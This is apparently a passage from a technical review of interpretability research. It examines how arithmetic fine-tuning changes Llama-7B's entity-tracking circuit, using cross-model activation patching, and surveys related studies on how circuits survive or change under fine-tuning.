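The value fetcher result gives little evidence of where the improvement arose, although it looks like the stronger of the two results. As in the object test, these heads supply the answer itself, so copying their outputs from any compatible model with an accuracy of 0.82 should bring Llama-7B close to 0.82, even if fine-tuning had improved only the position detectors.

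Comparing the patched Llama-7B's mistakes with Goat-7B's would show whether the patch simply passes on Goat-7B's answer. Goat-7B gets about 90 of 500 prompts wrong, and Llama-7B presumably gets some of those right. If the patched Llama-7B fails on the same prompts as Goat-7B, often with the same wrong object, the patch is passing on Goat-7B's answer.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives an example of weights changing in early layers while activations in later layers carry the effect. Laubrock studied why post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, made models worse on average at judging whether a human or an AI had written a German text. For two models with checkpoints from each stage, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. This implicated the weights in the early layers. But copying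 hidden states between checkpoints also transferred the change from the middle layers onward, if the states came from tokens after the text. Copying activations only at those later layers could have suggested that training had changed the later layers themselves.

Copying weights would test the value fetchers more directly. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives this method a different role from cross-model activation patching. If researchers copied only the weights of FLoat-7B's value fetchers into Llama-7B, those heads would have to use Llama-7B's own order index and its hidden states at the objects, so any gain would come from the heads.

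During the activation patch, Llama-7B's perceptrons and other heads kept running, including any heads that normally interfere with the answer, and accuracy still reached 0.82. So the gain doesn't require changes in the components that process the value fetchers' outputs. Interference earlier in the model could still matter, for example by distorting the order index before the value fetchers use it.

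With the heads outside Goat-7B's circuit ablated, Llama-7B had reached 0.77 using only its own weights and activations. Most of the gap can therefore close without patching in Goat-7B's outputs, so the full recovery doesn't show that those outputs contain something Llama-7B can't produce.

### The transmitters' outputs still need to be used

A transmitter that carries only an order index can't supply the answer "clock", so Llama-7B's own value fetchers still have to use the index to find the object. The gain from patching the transmitters is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning improved a particular piece of information, and that the base model could have used that information if it had received it. The gain also supports the general account of the circuit, because Llama-7B retrieves the object using an index that the fine-tuned model computed.

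This argument holds only if the transmitters don't also carry the object. Five of Goat-7B's transmitters are value fetchers in Llama-7B's circuit, and some of these may be among the 15 heads in the patch. If they are, and they still copy objects in Goat-7B, the patch brings part of the answer into Llama-7B. Prakash and colleagues report the gain for FLoat-7B too, and copied objects are a less likely explanation there because only one of its transmitters is a value fetcher in Llama-7B's circuit.

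The transmitter result doesn't show where the index became clearer, because these heads read the hidden state at the label in the question after the detectors and perceptrons have already changed it. A better detector would improve a transmitter's output, just as a better transmitter would improve a value fetcher's.

If the detectors were responsible, patching them should also help Llama-7B, but the study reports no such gain, so the transmitters themselves may have become better at reading the label's hidden state. However, the patch covered only 18 of the 40 detectors in Goat-7B's circuit, and the others kept writing Llama-7B's index to the same token. Incompatibility could also hide a gain, since more of Llama-7B's layers have to process the early heads' output.

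A better test would copy Goat-7B's whole hidden state at the label in the question, one layer at a time. This would transfer the combined output of all the detectors and perceptrons. If accuracy rose only from a certain layer onward, the index would have become clearer around that layer. If accuracy never rose, the improvement would have to come after that token, either in how the transmitters read the index or in later processing.

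### Separating a clearer index from better use of it

Arithmetic training could have made the order index more accurate, improved how the value fetchers respond to it, or both. The experiments so far copied the transmitters' outputs only from a fine-tuned model into the base model. Copying them from Llama-7B into Goat-7B as well would help separate these possibilities. The table shows the accuracies that two idealised accounts predict.

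| Transmitter outputs | Rest of the model | If only the index is clearer | If only its use is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Goat-7B | Llama-7B | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Llama-7B | Goat-7B | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Goat-7B | Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The second row is the published experiment. Its result lies between the two predictions, so fine-tuning could have improved both the index and its use. It could also have made only the index clearer, if the 15 patched heads carried only part of it. The experiment in the third row would help distinguish these explanations. If Goat-7B's accuracy stayed well above 0.66 with Llama-7B's index, better use of the index would have to explain part of the gain, assuming the patch had replaced most of the index.

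Mixing two models can also do damage that has nothing to do with the index, and this experiment needs a control for it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes one in a similar design, applied to carrying in arithmetic. The experiment uses two checkpoints of a model, one as the writer of hidden states and the other as the reader, in all four combinations. It takes pairs of problems that differ in whether the previous column passes on a carry. The effect of copying the writer's hidden states into the reader is

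Δ = m(h_opposite) − m(h_same)

where m is the reader's preference for the digit that the opposite carry would produce over the correct digit, measured in log-probability. The hidden states h_opposite come from the problem with the opposite carry, and h_same come from the problem the reader is working on. Both come from the writer, so subtracting one result from the other removes disruption that merely comes from crossing checkpoints. The experiment used only 15 pairs and is exploratory, so its design is more useful here than its findings.

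In the box task, h_opposite could come from a prompt that asks about the fifth box, and m could be the reader's preference for the fifth object in its list over the third. The prompts should have different objects, as in the position test, so that the copied states can't supply the answer. If both readers responded more strongly to Goat-7B's states than to Llama-7B's, Goat-7B would have the clearer index. If Goat-7B responded more strongly than Llama-7B to the same states, it would be better at using an index.

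Testing the claim about an enhanced representation of the object requires a different comparison. Researchers could copy only the value fetchers' attention weights from Goat-7B and let Llama-7B supply its own value vectors. If this recovered the whole gain, the fine-tuned heads would only be attending to the right object more reliably. If the gain appeared only when researchers copied the heads' complete outputs, those outputs would also be representing the object more clearly or more strongly.

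*The rephrase circuit*, a forum post about models that reword a sentence, patches head outputs from an instruction-tuned model into its base model and also compares where individual heads attend in each. In head L30H31, the attention weight between "quick" and "The" is 0.37 in the base model and 0.85 in the tuned one. The head behaves differently in the two models, but either a change in its weights or a change in its input could cause this.

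### Editing the order index in FLoat-7B

The edits along the order direction come closer to testing how well a model uses its index, because the researchers set the index themselves. Dai and colleagues repeated these edits in FLoat-7B and found that, as in Llama2-7B, more steps led the model to objects further down the list. So the order direction and its effect on the answer are present after arithmetic fine-tuning.

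Dai and colleagues also found a larger effect in FLoat-7B, measured by how much an edit raised an object's score, or logit, compared with the unedited run. For the fifth object, the largest rise was about 10 in FLoat-7B and about 5 in Llama2-7B, though the settings differed. They suggest that fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to the order direction, which might partly explain its higher accuracy.

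| | Llama2-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer edited | 8 | 10 |
| Step size v | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Scaling factor α | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Shift per step, αv | 7.5 | 12.75 |
| Largest rise in the fifth object's score | about 5 | about 10 |

Dai and colleagues describe the step as the same in both models. That is nearly true of v, but the edit multiplies v by α, so each step moved FLoat-7B's hidden state 1.7 times as far. If scores rose in proportion to the shift, this alone would turn a rise of 5 into one of 8.5. But an object's score falls again once the edit moves past its place, so dividing by 1.7 wouldn't make the figures comparable.

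FLoat-7B also doesn't descend from Llama2-7B, so a difference between them could reflect the original training as easily as the arithmetic.

Even with matching settings, a larger rise would be hard to interpret. FLoat-7B needed larger steps to move through the list in a similar way, so its order indices may be farther apart at layer 10 than Llama2-7B's are at layer 8. Wider spacing could make the index easier to read, or it could just reflect larger hidden states in that layer. A model that is generally more confident will also give a higher score to whichever object it selects.

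A fair comparison would edit Llama-7B and FLoat-7B at the same layer, with steps equal to each model's own average distance between neighbouring order indices, and count how often each model names the intended object. If FLoat-7B did so more often, that would be evidence that it uses the order direction better, because the edits would be the same size relative to each model's spacing. The current FLoat-7B result is much stronger evidence that the order direction survives fine-tuning than that fine-tuning makes the model more sensitive to it.

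### Later uses of cross-model patching

Other researchers have since applied the method to different kinds of fine-tuning. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses it to look for the components that produce conflicting facts in GPT-2 XL after fine-tuning on invented biographies that contradict each other, for example about which university a person graduated from.

*Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, a forum post, reverses the direction and copies activations from a base model into a version that LoRA training on bad medical advice had made unsafe. A search over 1,008 components selected 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19. The results on 36 medical questions that the search had not used were:

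| Model | Answers rated safe |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 3 of 36 |
| Fine-tuned, with the base model's activations at 17 heads | 27 of 36 |
| Base | 30 of 36 |

Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, stayed at 100%, so the patch caused no general damage that this test could detect. With only 36 questions, the gap between 27 and 30 is within sampling error. In any search over so many components, some will seem to help by chance, and the held-out questions also guard against this.

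This is a large effect for only 17 heads, and it is further evidence that a model stays compatible with its LoRA-tuned version. But it has the same limitation as the value fetcher result. The base model has processed the same question with its own weights, and by layers 12 to 19 its heads may already carry the results of earlier steps. The experiment shows where patching can restore safe behaviour, but training on the bad advice may have changed the weights elsewhere.

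*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) patches the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens instead of the outputs of chosen heads. According to Laubrock's summary of this line of work, swapping these keys and values between fine-tuned and base models transfers the fine-tuned behaviour mainly through the system prompt and the chat template, the fixed text around a user's message.

The same exchange could be applied to the box task, which has no chat template, by splitting the prompt between the statements and the question. Llama-7B would receive the keys and values that Goat-7B computed for the seven statements, then process the question itself. A rise in accuracy would mean that Goat-7B encodes the statements better, perhaps by marking each object's place more clearly. If accuracy stayed at 0.66, the improvement would more likely come from how Goat-7B processes the question. This experiment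 would also test the keys at the objects, which patching head outputs at the last token leaves unchanged.

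## Comparing base and fine-tuned models across training data and tasks

Prakash and colleagues studied one task in one base model and three fine-tuned versions, and they write that more tasks and models are needed to learn whether their result is typical. They found that arithmetic training improved retrieval and that the base model's circuit survived the training. Either finding could occur without the other, since a model could improve by building a new circuit or keep its circuit without improving.

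### Code, mathematics and alignment training

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* compares each model with a version of it trained further on code, mathematics or alignment data. Alignment tuning here means making a model more useful in conversation, for example by training it on instructions or human preferences.

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal used the original box task, including the operations. The prompt included two worked examples, and the models had to list what every box contained. Software forced their output into the right format. The table gives the results for boxes that at least one operation had changed, with percentages where the researchers published numbers.

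| Further training | Models | Result of the further training |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Llama 2 13B and 70B, Code Llama | consistent gain |
| Code | DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek-Coder | consistent gain |
| Code | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama | small gain, mostly with one operation |
| Code | Gemma 8B, CodeGemma | small gain, with one or two operations |
| Mathematics | Llama-7B, FLoat-7B | 4.34% to 5.85% |
| Mathematics | Mistral 7B, OpenMathMistral | mostly a loss |
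| Mathematics | DeepSeek-Coder, DeepSeek-Math | little change |
| Mathematics | Code Llama 34B, Llemma 34B | 45.46% to 47.86% |
| Alignment | Llama 2, DeepSeek and Gemma base models | gains, larger in smaller models |
| Alignment | their code-trained versions | mixed |

Training on code helped most consistently, although results for the 7B and 8B models suggest that this requires a large enough model or enough code. Training on mathematics brought marginal gains at best. According to the abstract, alignment tuning has no consistent benefit, while according to the conclusion, it consistently benefits base models. Both statements fit the results, because the effect was inconsistent only for code-trained models. The best model, Code Llama 70B-Instruct, had both code and alignment training and reached 64.9%.

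FLoat-7B appears in both studies. Its gain of 1.5 percentage points over Llama-7B on changed boxes means little, because neither model beat a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned with each box. On boxes that no operation had changed, FLoat-7B scored 89.33% and Llama-7B scored 97.93%. These boxes are the closest match to the simplified task of Prakash and colleagues, where FLoat-7B's accuracy is 0.16 higher than Llama-7B's on a scale of 0 to 1.

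The wording may explain the reversal, because the original task allows a copying shortcut that Prakash and colleagues removed by reversing the statements. If so, arithmetic training may have improved lookup by order while making the model slightly worse at plain copying. It may also have made the model worse at following worked examples, which the simplified task doesn't include. Testing both models on the original wording without examples, and on the reversed wording with them, would separate these effects. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal warn that the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

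Vicuna-7B showed no gain on the simplified task, although alignment tuning improved base models. This may be because those models were tuned with a range of methods and data, while Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned only on conversations. The gains may also come from better handling of operations, which the simplified task leaves out.

These comparisons are not a good test of the effect of mathematics training on its own. OpenMathMistral's training data was 1.5 gigabytes, far less than the 500 billion tokens of Code Llama's additional training. DeepSeek-Math was trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematics, but it started from a model already trained on code. The comparison includes no base model trained on a similar amount of mathematics but no code.

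Arithmetic training doesn't reliably improve entity tracking. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B both show the 0.16 gain over Llama-7B on the particular prompts used for that model, but they share a base model and a dataset. It's hard to know whether the gain is specific to Llama-7B until someone runs the other pairs on the simplified task, which would be easy to do.

### Why arithmetic might help

One possible reason is practice in matching items by their order. Goat's training data contain a good deal of this. For a multiplication with several digits in both numbers, Liu and Low had the model write out steps such as:

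> 512 × 347 = 512 × (300 + 40 + 7) = 512 × 300 + 512 × 40 + 512 × 7 = 153600 + 20480 + 3584 = 174080 + 3584 = 177664

To write 3584, the model must return to the third product in the preceding expression after working through the first two. This resembles retrieving the third object in a list. The next step adds the first two terms and copies the rest, so the model must again track which terms it has used.

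Addition also requires alignment, because the model must combine digits of the same place value from two numbers that may differ in length. Llama treats each digit as one token, and Goat writes the sum directly, from left to right. The May 2023 version of GPT-4 was correct 94.1% of the time when adding two 16-digit numbers, but only 9.4% of the time when adding a 16-digit number and an 8-digit number. Goat-7B scored about 97% on both. Liu and Low suggest that GPT-4 had trouble aligning the digits because it splits numbers into tokens inconsistently.

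The match with the box task is inexact because digits of the same place value have the same rank counted from the right, whereas the order index in the box task seems to count mainly from the start of the list. Liu and Low tested Goat only on arithmetic, and Prakash and colleagues had only models trained on the full mixture of problems, so neither study tests whether practice with order caused the gain.

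Fine-tuning on separate parts of the data could test whether practice with alignment explains the improvement on the box task. Liu and Low also fine-tuned models on single skills, such as copying a number, comparing two numbers or putting several in order of size. If a model trained only to copy did as well on the box task as one trained on addition, practice with alignment would be an unlikely explanation. Training on copying alone could plausibly help by making the model more likely to answer with a word from the prompt. If many of Llama-7B's wrong answers are words that aren't in the list, a stronger tendency to copy could remove those errors without making the model any better at tracking order.

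Arithmetic training may instead reduce interference from other heads, which the ablation results suggest but don't establish. This is plausible because almost every token in an arithmetic answer has one correct value, so any head that pushes the model towards another token raises the training loss. In conversation, many continuations are acceptable, which could explain why Vicuna-7B gained nothing.

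Liu and Low trained Goat-7B by applying LoRA only to the query, key, value and output matrices in each attention layer. Its perceptrons therefore have the same weights as Llama-7B's, and its whole gain must come from attention heads that attend to different tokens or produce different outputs. Changes to attention alone could improve the use of order or reduce interference. FLoat-7B, whose perceptrons could also change, reached the same accuracy, so changing them doesn't seem to have added much.

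The most general explanation is that training on structured text of any kind improves entity tracking. Prakash and colleagues connect their result to the earlier finding that models trained on code do better at the original box task. This explanation has the most direct behavioural evidence of the three, but the evidence is mixed, because code helped and mathematics mostly didn't. The amounts of data also differ greatly. If Goat's million questions and answers average 100 tokens each, they total 0.1 billion tokens, about one five-thousandth of Code Llama's additional training. An effect that needs hundreds of billions of tokens of code is unlikely to come from such a small arithmetic dataset. Something more specific in the data, such as alignment or copying, seems more likely.

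### Old abilities in small models

Researchers can more easily study whether a circuit typically survives fine-tuning when they have set up the model's abilities themselves. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of letters generated by a formal grammar. One task was to count how often a given letter (a, b or c) occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count only b.

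In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared exactly one more time than a, so a model could succeed by counting a and adding one, without learning to count b. The researchers also varied the share of counting examples in pretraining that required counting b, from 0.1% to 30%.

Models with little relevant pretraining used the shortcut. When Jain and colleagues removed just 5 to 15 neurons from a model fine-tuned at a low learning rate, it could count *a* again and got worse at the new task. They call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. Models with more relevant pretraining learnt to count *b* properly, even when the shortcut worked for most of the training examples. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning these models mainly amplifies an ability they already have.

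When trained to count a again, fine-tuned models with enough practice on b relearnt the task within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little practice took about 3,000. A comparison model that had only ever learnt to count b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a.

A test with more natural language gave similar results. Jain and colleagues trained models to write short children's stories, some with a plot twist, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. To compare these models with one that had never seen twists in pretraining, they trained all of them to write twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for two models that started at the same level.

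| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had learnt twists, then trained not to use them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Had never learnt twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first model's early lead is good evidence that it retained some of what it had learned about twists, even though this was no longer visible in its behaviour. The lead was gone by 3,000 steps, as expected if the other model only needed more time to learn.

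These experiments are better evidence that existing abilities survive fine-tuning than they are for the explanation of Llama-7B's gain. Jain and colleagues trained a model on a new task and checked whether the old ability remained, while arithmetic training improved an ability that the training data never exercised directly. Survival also depended on how strongly the training changed the model. In a transformer compiled from a program that counts occurrences of a, attention stayed on a after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. At a higher rate, it shifted only when the shortcut wasn't available.

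### When the base model performs poorly

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* reports much larger changes and contrasts them with the findings of Prakash and colleagues. It argues that the earlier studies chose tasks the base model could already do fairly well, or trained on general data instead of the task itself. In either case, the model may have little need for new mechanisms.

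The study therefore used mathematical tasks on which the base model mostly failed, and trained the models on those same tasks. The researchers mainly used Pythia-1.4B with LoRA and extracted a circuit at successive checkpoints, each time keeping the top 5% of connections. They measured the change in a circuit's heads and perceptrons (its nodes), and in the connections between them, as

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ (changes from checkpoint t to t+1) / (size of the initial circuit) × 100%

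where n is the number of steps between checkpoints. On the three tasks they report in the main text, the connections changed two to three times as much as the nodes. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, and the circuit changed less and less as training went on.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Prakash and colleagues counted shared heads, not individual connections. A circuit can keep most of its heads while the connections between them change, and the study did find that the nodes stayed similar. The higher figure for connections is also partly due to how circuits are measured. A head stays in the circuit as long as one of its many connections does, so connections can change without affecting the count of heads. And because the cut-off is fixed at 5%, a small change in a connection's score can add it to the circuit or remove it.

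In a further experiment, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with larger LoRA matrices in the five layers whose connections had changed most. As a control, they used the larger matrices in five random layers instead, which kept the number of trained parameters the same. They averaged the accuracies over five runs.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Extra capacity in random layers | Extra capacity in the layers that changed most |
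|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 81.7% | 92.2% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 97.7% | 99.4% |

The chosen layers did better on all five tasks, by more than ten points on number sequences. If the changes in connections were pure noise, they shouldn't have pointed to layers where extra capacity helps. This is evidence that something relevant to the task changes in those layers, but it doesn't show that each new connection matters or that the model computes its answers in a new way.

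Llama-7B already answers two thirds of the box prompts correctly, so on this account one would expect its circuit to survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on the full box task, which includes operations, would be a harder test because the model starts near 4% accuracy there and the order-based lookup can't give the right answer by itself.

### Overlap and continued function

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) finds that circuits change even faster when a model is trained on new facts. The study continued a model's pretraining on text about facts and compared its circuits after each epoch, or pass through the data. Overlap with the base model's circuit fell sharply in the first epoch and kept declining, although the new text resembled the original training data.

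But they also ran the base model's circuit in the later checkpoints, much as Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B's heads in Goat-7B. It performed best in the last epochs, when it overlapped little with the newly found circuits. So the connections missing from the new circuits could still perform the task, which is further evidence that low overlap doesn't establish a change of mechanism.

Circuit size also changed in different directions across studies. Goat-7B's circuit was larger than Llama-7B's, but *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that circuits were about half their original size after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, using the same search rules for both models. That study trained directly on the tasks it tested and measured size by counting connections, so it doesn't show that Goat-7B's circuit should have shrunk. But it weakens the case that fine-tuning generally makes circuits larger.

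The training method also affects how much of a circuit survives fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores for its own answers. At peak performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit than supervised fine-tuning had. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B both came from supervised training, so the Llama-7B circuit survived the method that preserved less of the base circuit in this comparison.

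### Context use and reasoning

Some of the more recent evidence for reuse concerns how well models base their answers on the text they are given. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which itself argues that later training tunes a mechanism from pretraining, cites Gupta and Gupta (2026) on this ability. According to its summary of their work, the gains from two common training methods came largely from mechanisms that the starting model already had. The box task also requires answering from a given text, so this evidence is probably a better guide to Llama-7B than experiments on arithmetic or new facts.

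Two papers reach different conclusions about reasoning training, which teaches models to work through problems in many written steps. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) argues that it reuses representations already in the base model, while *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) concludes that it reorganises a model's internal dynamics globally. The second paper treats a written solution as a series of switches between a limited number of internal states. Across four benchmarks and models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the reasoning models had more clearly differentiated switching patterns than their base models.

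When the researchers transplanted these dynamics into base models, performance on difficult problems improved, so the base models must have been able to use them, just as Llama-7B could use activations from Goat-7B. A reasoning model could keep most of its base model's components but use them in a different order over a long solution. The box experiments couldn't detect such a change because they measure the prediction of a single token.
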